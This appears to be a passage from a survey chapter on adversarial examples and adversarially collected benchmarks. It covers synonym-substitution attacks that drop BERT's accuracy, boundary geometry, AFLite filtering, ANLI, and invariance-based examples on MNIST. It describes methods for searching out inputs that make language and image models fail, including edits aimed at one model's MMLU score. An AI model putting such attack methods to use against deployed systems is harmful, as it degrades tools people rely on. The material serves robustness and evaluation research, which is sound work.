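The program then takes the most influential word and tries synonyms such as "riveting". It rejects any substitute that is a different part of speech or makes the new sentence too dissimilar from the old one. If any remaining substitutes change the prediction, the program keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

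This search reduced the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model in 2019, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDb film reviews. It changed about 6% of the words and queried the model 1,134 times per review on average. The drop measures robustness only if the substitutions keep the correct label. That is doubtful, because *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning.

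A text search also gives a rougher estimate of the distance to the decision boundary than an image search, because the number of changed words depends on the list of synonyms and the order in which the program tries them. If the search fails, a different list might still contain a word that changes the prediction.

### The boundary around a photograph

The shortest perturbation gives the distance to the boundary in only one direction. The boundary might be close only in that direction, like a spike pointing at the image, or in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

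The experiment used 100 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. For each image, a search found the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until there were 50. The experiment also located the boundary along 100 random directions that combined these perturbations.

The table shows how accuracy falls as perturbations get longer, in the nearest direction and in the tenth. The naturally trained network learned from ordinary images only. Lengths are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

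| Length of perturbation | Natural training, nearest direction | Natural training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
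| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 is very small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each value by about two of the 255 steps. For the naturally trained network, that length was enough to cause an error on every image in each of the first ten directions.

The distance grew slowly after the first few directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. This is evidence against the spike picture. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, and Paiton and colleagues argue that their results contradict the idea that these examples are isolated. Random sampling can still miss them, because in a space with 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average less than 2% of its squared length in those 50 directions.

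Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at points between a test image and a perturbed version of it, and at points between two test images. The boundary curved more strongly near the perturbed images. At every point they measured, it bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It also curved more in the directions found by the search than in random ones.

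In the paper's measurements, adversarial training moved the boundary further from the inputs and made it flatter, although the abstract is worded as if the distances shrank along with the curvature. For example, at a perturbation length of 0.25 in the nearest direction, accuracy was 79.93% with adversarial training and 1.91% without it. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of architecture did.

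Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. In the smaller of the two architectures, it made the mix of wrong classes reached along the 50 directions more even for every class except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that closeness to the boundary is then a weaker indicator of similarity in meaning.

Some of the longer perturbations may have changed the correct label. One image of a ship, with a perturbation of length 1.12, could be mistaken for a car at first glance, but an image of a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 still clearly showed a horse.

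The distances are upper bounds, because a better search might find shorter perturbations. The averages for the random directions may well be too low, because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. This left out up to 60% of the sampled directions for the naturally trained network, and the boundary may be further away in those directions. Results on MNIST followed similar trends, but the distances were much larger, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

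### Useful patterns and individual flaws

The boundary may run so close to ordinary images because networks use patterns people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label $y$, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot \phi(x)] > 0$. It is robust if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation. A useful but non-robust feature helps the network classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its sign.

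They tested whether networks rely on such features by training on images that looked mislabelled. For example, they might perturb a photograph of a dog slightly until a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still clearly see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In another version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned only the visible shapes would have got almost every test image wrong. The trained network still reached 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs. In these cases the model's boundary is close to the image because the model uses real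 regularities in the data that people ignore when they decide the true label.

This would also explain why perturbations transfer. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so reversing one of these features can mislead several networks. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, one network's error rate on perturbations made for another ranged from 2% to 87%.

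Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues later found one. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and gave them perturbed images that had fooled the original. They then measured how much the copies' outputs changed, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. If the outputs barely changed, the perturbation had exploited a flaw specific to the original network.

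With a max-norm bound of 1/255, 23.1% of the successful perturbations moved the copies by less than 0.01 on this scale, and 64.3% by less than 0.1. With a bound of 8/255, the shares were 0.0% and 0.2%. The tightest bound therefore revealed many flaws specific to one network, while the looser bound mostly revealed patterns that all the copies had learned.

Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations designed not to affect the copies. When they repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with these, accuracy on ordinary photographs was near chance. These perturbations were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the original network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial perturbations. The two kinds probably form a continuum, since one perturbation can exploit both a shared pattern and an individual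 flaw.

Errors can also be specific to one language model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) reports edits to questions that lowered one model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while barely changing other models' scores.

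## Data collected or filtered to make a model fail

Researchers can also look for a model's errors by building harder tests, usually without making small edits to existing items. In adversarial collection, people write new items and keep those that a chosen target model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, a program takes a finished dataset and removes the items that are easy for the target model.

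### Writing until the model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used adversarial collection to build ANLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Each crowd worker received a short passage and a label, such as contradiction, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The worker then saw the probability the model assigned to each of the three labels. If the model predicted the correct label, the worker tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

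When the model got a hypothesis wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third decided if they disagreed. One passage was about melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker asked to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted entailment. Two of the three checkers chose contradiction, and one chose neutral.

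The target in the first round was BERT. Nie and colleagues then ran two more rounds against RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, which they trained on the new data as well. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the flaws of a single copy. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of the hypotheses in the first round to 8.6% in the third. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training data also includes hypotheses that the model got right.

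*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar procedure to reading comprehension. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the F1 score between the model's answer and the worker's was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, in a dataset now known as AdversarialQA. A question stayed in the test data if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. The questions written against stronger models were also harder for people, and human F1 fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF questions to 73.7 on the RoBERTa ones.

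### Removing the easy items

The best-known filtering method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it on a set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to several other datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the data, and set that part aside.
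2. Run the target model on each remaining item and record its representation, the list of numbers that the model computes just before its output.
3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part, and use it to predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that match its label.
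5. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they reach a set threshold. Then go back to step 3, and stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

The score for item $i$ is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

where $y_i$ is the item's label and $E(i)$ holds the predictions from classifiers that did not train on it. For example, if 20 classifiers predict an item's label and 18 get it right, the score is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, the program could remove the item.

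A linear classifier can do well only by using patterns that the representation already makes obvious. If it repeatedly gets an item right after training on other items, the item probably follows a common pattern in the data, such as the link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. The pattern may be a misleading shortcut or a sound rule that makes the item easy.

Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa to filter SNLI from 550,000 training items to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy was 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% on the filtered one. When trained on a random sample of the same size, RoBERTa still reached 88.3%, so having less training data explains little of the fall. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the filter removed many items that were easy but valid.

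### Errors without neighbours

Neither ANLI nor AFLite produces contrast sets or adversarial perturbations. An ANLI hypothesis usually has no pivot, meaning an original example that it edits, so it has nothing to stay close to and no earlier label to keep or change. AFLite removes items from a dataset without editing them. Because it scores each item separately, it could keep one of two neighbouring items and remove the other.

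The model mislabels the melee hypothesis, but this error reveals little about where the model's boundary or the true one lies. Deleting "ranged and" would produce "Melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat", which the passage entails. If the model predicted entailment for both versions, its mistake on the original would be overstability.

Someone could also reword the original so that it still contradicts the passage. If the model labelled the new wording correctly, its mistake on the original would be oversensitivity. The same model could have both faults, and we cannot tell from the original item alone whether it has either.

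Adversarial collection sometimes resembles a search for a perturbation. A worker might slightly reword an example the model gets right until the model gets it wrong, so that the last two versions form a neighbouring pair with the same label. But ANLI's test set would contain only the version the model got wrong.

The target model's score on a test built to make it fail does not measure how often it makes errors in general. BERT scored 91.3% on SNLI but 0% on the first round of ANLI, because Nie and colleagues kept only items that BERT got wrong.

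### How the target model biases the test

Some of the errors are specific to one trained copy of the target model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data from different random starting points and tested the new copies on the questions that workers had written against the original. The original answered none of them exactly right, while the new copies got 19.7% right on average, so the original's failure on roughly a fifth of the questions depended on chance in its training run.

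Other errors are common to a whole type of model. The ANLI results show this when BERT and RoBERTa are trained on the same data (SNLI and MNLI, another dataset for natural language inference). The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI round 1 (against BERT) | ANLI round 2 (against RoBERTa) | ANLI round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

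RoBERTa beats BERT on MNLI but does worse than BERT on the two rounds that workers wrote against RoBERTa, though only slightly worse in the second. Both models score below 33%, the level of guessing, so they share many errors. Nie and colleagues also found that the ensembles of RoBERTa models used as targets scored below chance, and concluded that workers had found weaknesses of that class of model, not just of one model.

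In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of the target model on a larger scale. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training data and then filtered separate test data. They filtered four datasets (MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions) with each of 18 target models, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

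Filtering with a stronger target generally lowered every model's score. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test data, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target, a version of DeBERTa. Scores fell less on the commonsense questions, where most models stayed far above chance.

The ranking of the models also depended on which target model was used to filter the data. Part of this may be noise, because filtering MNLI and SNLI with strong targets left all the models with scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the order.

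When the target and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always fell several places from its rank on the full data. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking. Noise does not explain these drops, because random changes would have moved some models up, and none rose. A comparison on data filtered with one of the competing models is therefore unfair to that model.

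Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in ANLI, where RoBERTa scored well below chance on the second and third rounds while most other models scored close to chance. They did not draw a strong conclusion about data collected to make a model fail, because only two of their models were among the targets of ANLI and AdversarialQA.

### Disputed and wrong labels

A model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the label is wrong. These cases make up a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong labels and a model answers all 20 correctly. Those items account for 9% of its apparent failures if it makes 200 real errors on the other items, and half if it makes only 20.

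MNLI and SNLI record the labels that five people gave each test item. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the target model, the less these people agreed on the items that remained after filtering. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed first. The disputed items could be mislabelled, ambiguous or simply difficult, and the data does not show which. Phang and colleagues therefore consider plain accuracy a poor measure on such items and suggest testing whether models can predict the distribution of people's answers.

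The same concern applies to newer tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, instructed its reviewers to discard any exact-answer question that a model had answered correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The study did not check questions that the models had answered correctly, so it is unclear how much of this error rate came from selecting questions that models failed. People may also make more mistakes when writing difficult questions.

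### A randomized comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial collection gives better training data. They randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that fooled BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups used the same pool of Wikipedia passages. The study had 984 participants, including those who checked the questions.

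Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage, and those with a target model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. From the BERT group's questions, the researchers made one training set of those that fooled the model and another drawn at random from all of them. They matched both with a set from the group without a model, using the same passages and the same number of questions per passage. They did the same for ELECTRA.

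The table shows exact-match scores for RoBERTa, which was not a target, after training on each of the three BERT-related sets. The first three rows are adversarial tests from AdversarialQA. The other rows are some of the 12 datasets in MRQA, a 2019 shared task that tested how well models answer questions from new sources.

| Test data | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on questions written without a model |
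|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| AdversarialQA, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial data improved performance on adversarial tests but usually reduced it on data from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets when it was trained on questions written without a model in the loop than when it was trained on adversarial questions, by more than ten points on six of them. DROP, whose creators also used a model in the loop, was an exception. Training on randomly chosen attempts to fool the model also usually gave better results than training on only the successful ones.

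The questions help explain this. In the development data, 148 questions from the group without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of the randomly sampled attempts to fool BERT and only 50 of the successful ones. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to avoid these questions because BERT was good at finding dates and names. Since workers were assigned to groups at random, either the target model or chance must have caused the difference.

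The experiment was about training data, but the same bias would affect a test set. A test made from the questions the model got wrong would contain few questions about dates, so a new model that was bad at dates might do well on it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an initial question to edit. That question would serve as the missing pivot and make the procedure more like a search for an adversarial perturbation, although an edit could also change the answer.

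### The case for looking for failures

The main advantage of these methods is that nobody has to know in advance what a model gets wrong. Experts write a contrast set from a list of phenomena, and Gardner and colleagues advised them to do this without a model. A shortcut that no expert has noticed will not be on the list, and Le Bras and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for using AFLite.

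Some evidence suggests that AFLite removes such shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, where models fail if they rely on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. When the hypothesis was a continuous part of the premise but did not follow from it, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI. The filtered data was only a third as large, and AFLite was given no information about word overlap.

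Researchers can work out afterwards what the errors have in common. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled the items in ANLI's three development sets by hand according to the kinds of inference they require, to find out which kinds were hardest for models. Researchers could use the results to choose phenomena for a contrast set, but the choice would depend on ANLI's target models.

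Repeating the collection against updated models can make the data less dependent on one target model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, one wrote against a fixed model, and one wrote against a model that was retrained after each round. The researchers then trained models on each group's data and tested them on about 1,000 items that experts had written without a model.

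After the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the highest accuracy. After all 20 rounds, the data written against the updated model gave the best results, ahead of the data written against the fixed model and with 26% fewer errors than the data written without a model. This differs from the result of Kaushik and colleagues, who collected only one round.

The two studies also tested different kinds of generalization. Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages and tested models on items about those same ten, while the MRQA datasets came from many other sources. Every updated target was a version of RoBERTa, so the experiment shows a benefit from updating the target but doesn't show whether using different types of model would help.

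### Collection against newer models

Companies and researchers still use this approach with language models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, grades answers against a checklist for each question. Question writers could submit a draft, see an automatic score and revise the draft. A question passed only if the models tested on it met, on average, no more than 60% of its checklist. This process resembles ANLI's, except that it measures partial success instead of whether a label is right or wrong.

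A program can also search for difficult material by itself. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate about 3,200 topics and looked for the ones whose texts were hardest to translate. At each step, their program either tried a new topic or took another text from the topic that looked hardest so far. It used 6% of the resources an exhaustive search would have needed and found topics that were nearly as hard, the hardest being the difference between prison and jail.

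Xu and colleagues chose the topics using average scores from three translation systems, but they also compared the systems separately. Out of about 3,000 topics, the ten hardest for Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average difficulty rank of about 10 for Google Translate and 31 for the smaller model Gemma 3, so difficulty carried over well between models. It carried over less well between languages, as the ten hardest topics for Chinese had an average rank of 314 for German.

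Xu and colleagues also report that difficult texts showed clearer differences between models than randomly chosen texts did, and gave a ranking closer to the one from the full set. This is compatible with the unstable rankings that Phang and colleagues found. The strongest filters had pushed accuracy on MNLI close to guessing, while translation scores, which run from 0 to 100, were still far enough apart to distinguish the models.

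This kind of search can also exploit the scoring method. When Xu and colleagues guided the search with only one automatic metric, MetricX, difficulty by that metric rose from 17.3 to 20.1 between steps 2,000 and 20,000. Difficulty by a second metric fell from 6.47 to 5.74, so the search was increasingly finding texts that only MetricX scored badly. Averaging the two metrics during the search gave a better balance between them.

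Even a well-made test of failures becomes outdated, because the failures belong to the models of its time. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured this by comparing skilled people with above-average models. They estimate each group's chance of answering a question correctly and take the difference, $\mu$. Their score for the question is

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + \kappa)$$

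where $\delta$ measures how much the experts' estimated chances of success vary and $\kappa$ measures how well the question separates stronger from weaker answerers. A positive score means that people do better than models. Disagreement among experts lowers the score of a question that may be ambiguous.

They applied the measure to four adversarial datasets, using models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions, started with the highest score but lost much of it over the next four years. Bamboogle, whose questions require combining two facts, and the fact-checking dataset FM2 have both had negative scores since 2022. By 2024, models were better than people at questions such as "What is the capital of the second largest state in the US by area?"

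## Label-changing edits that a model ignores, and the trade-off with robustness

An invariance-based adversarial example is a small edit that changes the correct answer but not the model's prediction. Contrast sets also contain small edits that change the correct answer, whether or not a model's prediction changes. Training a model to ignore small edits for adversarial robustness can also make it ignore edits that change the correct answer.

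### From unlimited edits to small ones

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) defines these examples without limiting the size of the edit. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Some of those numbers are the class scores, and the classifier uses only these to pick a label. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. A gradient-based search produced the same failure in ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

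Tramèr and colleagues added a size limit, because without one the attack is trivial. To "edit" an image of an 8, one could replace it with any ordinary image of another digit that the model happens to read as an 8. Their definition starts from an input $x$ that the model labels correctly. Another input $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

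The new label must also be a real one, so turning a 3 into a scribble does not count.

The same image can be an invariance-based example or an adversarial perturbation, depending on which image was edited to make it. Suppose people read an image as a 5 and the model classifies it as a 3. If the edit started from a 3 that the model classified correctly, the image is an invariance-based example, because the correct label changed but the prediction did not. If it started from a correctly classified 5, the image is an adversarial perturbation, because only the prediction changed. When the size of the edit is limited, there may be a suitable starting image for only one of these cases.

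### Why one radius cannot prevent both errors

The usual goal of adversarial training is to keep a model's prediction constant within some radius $\varepsilon$ of each training item. That works well only if the edits inside the radius are the ones that keep the label.

The pivot in the earlier example with two features is $(3, 2)$. Suppose the true label is positive exactly when $x_1$ is above 1. Lowering $x_1$ by 2.1 gives $(0.9, 2)$, which is negative. Lowering $x_2$ by 3 gives $(3, -1)$, which is still positive. The point with the changed label is therefore closer to the pivot than the point with the same label. The table shows what happens at these two points if a model's prediction stays positive everywhere within a given distance of the pivot.

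| Prediction constant within | Label-changing edit, 2.1 away | Label-keeping edit, 3 away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Could be right or wrong | Could be right or wrong |
| 2.5 | Must be wrong | Could be right or wrong |
| 3.5 | Must be wrong | Must be right |

No radius guarantees the right answer at both points. The classifier from the earlier example, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 7$, gets both wrong. Its score is 3.7 at $(0.9, 2)$, so it still predicts positive (overstability), and $-2$ at $(3, -1)$, so it switches to negative (oversensitivity).

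For the general case, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest edit that gives an input $x$ with label $y$ a different real label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here $\bot$ is the "garbage" value for inputs that nobody can label. In the example, $\varepsilon^*$ is 2. If the training radius is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model may still change its prediction on label-keeping edits further out. Once the radius reaches $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model has to ignore at least one edit that changes the label. Because $\varepsilon^*$ varies between items, a radius that suits one image may be too large for another.

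A model can still avoid both errors. A classifier that predicts positive whenever $x_1$ is above 1 gets every point in the example right, because its prediction depends on $x_1$ and stays the same however much $x_2$ changes. The trade-off arises from requiring a model to be equally stable in every direction.

### Why nobody can simply use a better distance

One way to avoid the trade-off would be to use a distance that matches the labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are closer to it than any input with a different label. The Euclidean norm is not aligned in this sense, because the pineapple and the random noise were edits of equal size to their goldfinch photograph.

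They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that never makes a mistake. The proof has two directions.

An aligned distance for handwritten digits would make it possible to build a classifier that is always right. The classifier would need only one labelled image of each digit, and would give any new image the label of the closest of the ten. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the labelled 7 is the closest, because it is the only one with the same label.

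Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it does not. Images with the same label are then always closer than images with different labels.

Anyone who could build a perfectly aligned distance would therefore not need to train a robust classifier with it. However, the lemma covers only perfect alignment over all inputs, so an imperfect distance might still be good enough for small edits to ordinary items.

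### Digits that people read differently

To see whether real models make this error, Tramèr and colleagues edited digits from MNIST. In 2020, MNIST was the only image dataset on which researchers could train models to withstand large perturbations. They made the edits without using the models they later tested, and they compare the task to that of Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers, who rewrote film reviews.

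To edit an 8, for example, their program made slightly rotated, shifted, slanted or resized copies of the training images of all other digits, then found the copy closest to the 8. One version of the program limited the number of changed pixels. It grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to pick the result that looked most like the new digit. Changing a single cluster was enough to turn one 8 into a 3. Another version used the max norm and moved every pixel towards the new digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand.

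Forty people then labelled the images. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the edit | Program's edits that changed the label | Handmade edits that changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 55% | – |
| Max norm of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Max norm of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The successful pixel edits changed a median of 25 pixels out of 784. The handmade edits show that the program missed many possible label-changing edits. At a max norm of 0.4, nearly nine in ten of the digits that the researcher tried could become a different digit, so a model whose prediction stays constant within that bound must be wrong near most digits.

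Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the edits for which the judges' most common label differed from the original. The table shows the models' agreement with people on the pixel edits alongside their robust accuracy against ordinary adversarial perturbations of up to 25 pixels. Other researchers had published the ABS, Binary-ABS and $\ell_0$ Sparse defences.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on label-changing edits |
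|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| Adversarial training, max norm | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% |
| $\ell_0$ Sparse | 45% | 38% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean norm | 40% | 27% |

All five defended models agreed with people less often than the undefended model did. But agreement did not fall steadily as robustness to perturbations rose. Binary-ABS withstood the most perturbations, yet it agreed with people more often than two less robust models. Adversarial training with the max norm gave no protection against pixel changes but still lowered agreement by 24 points. The models also differ in design, so robustness may not be the only reason their agreement with people differs.

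In a more controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained a single architecture with max-norm bounds from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the bound rose, and even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 agreed less than an undefended one did. Training also did harm at edit sizes where it gave little protection. A network trained with a bound of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it ignored more label-changing edits of size 0.3 and above than an undefended network did.

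The undefended network agreed with people on only 33% of the successful max-norm edits at 0.3, though this figure comes from just about 20 images.

Other experiments on MNIST also suggest this trade-off. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a network on handmade label-changing edits from the 2020 study. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on these edits from 80.0% to 57.9%, and on ordinary digits only from 99.9% to 96.2%.

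### A proof that the prediction stays the same

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a defended network with a proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test set was at least 87% under any max-norm change of up to 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their program's edits at 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones. It gave the original label for 96% of them, but its labels matched the human judges' on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade edits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

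A network that never reacted to any edit would have scored almost the same. The program changed the label of 37% of its digits and the handmade edits changed 88%, so such a network would have been right on about 63% and 12% of them, respectively.

The proof correctly shows that the prediction stays the same, but this amounts to robust accuracy only if the correct label stays the same too. The definition of robust error assumes that it does, so a model can have a low robust error and still be wrong on edits within the bound that change the label.

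### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues suggest two reasons why a network can ignore edits that turn one digit into another and still classify ordinary digits well. First, MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the training data may contain no pair of different digits as close together as an original and its edited version. Second, the data must also contain patterns, which they call overly robust features, that predict the label and persist even when an edit is large enough to change the correct label.

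One candidate is the number of bright pixels. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good indicator of an 8, and max-norm noise of 0.4 does not destroy that link. But a lot of ink does not make an image an 8, and the link is presumably very weak among all the images that people would recognize as digits.

They show how such features could mislead training in a simple classification task. Feature $x_1$ is either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and its sign is the true label. Feature $x_2$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. Among all possible inputs, the two signs might agree only 50.5% of the time. But dataset builders tend to remove unusual items, and the signs might agree 95.5% of the time in the cleaned data.

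Suppose researchers train a classifier on the cleaned data to withstand max-norm changes of 0.6. If it used $x_1$, a change of 0.6 could always reverse its prediction, so its robust accuracy would be zero. If it used $x_2$, no allowed change could reverse its prediction, and its robust accuracy would be 95.5%. Training would therefore favour $x_2$. But changing the input $(0.5, 1)$ to $(-0.1, 1)$ makes the true label negative, and a classifier that uses $x_2$ would still predict positive.

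This account complements Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial perturbations. Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse make a model oversensitive, while those that predict it in the dataset but are too hard to reverse make the model overstable.

If overly robust features cause the problem, training data that breaks their link with the label should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before perturbing them. The networks then agreed with people more often on label-changing edits, and high robustness at large bounds became harder to achieve, as the account predicts. Networks trained with large bounds still did worse on these edits than an undefended network.

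### Photographs at the standard bound

MNIST is an extreme case because a max-norm bound of 0.4 is more than twelve times the usual bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Researchers had generally considered 8/255 too small to change what a photograph shows.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this on the best model they had trained, which had 73.71% robust accuracy at that bound. A standard set of attacks fooled the model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid.

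In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. The perturbation had in effect produced a picture of a different class, so a changed prediction was reasonable. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Robust accuracy counts all 727 invalid images as errors, so a model could score 100% only by ignoring changes that people notice. Without these images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

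Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the perturbed test images correctly, and they predict that robust accuracy will level off at the same point as models and datasets grow. Their three human judges all belonged to the research team, so the estimate is rough. The model's robustness probably helps explain why so many images were invalid. Earlier work found that perturbations fool people more easily when the network under attack is robust. Faint noise can be enough to fool a fragile network but not a robust one, so an attack on a robust network has to change what the image shows.

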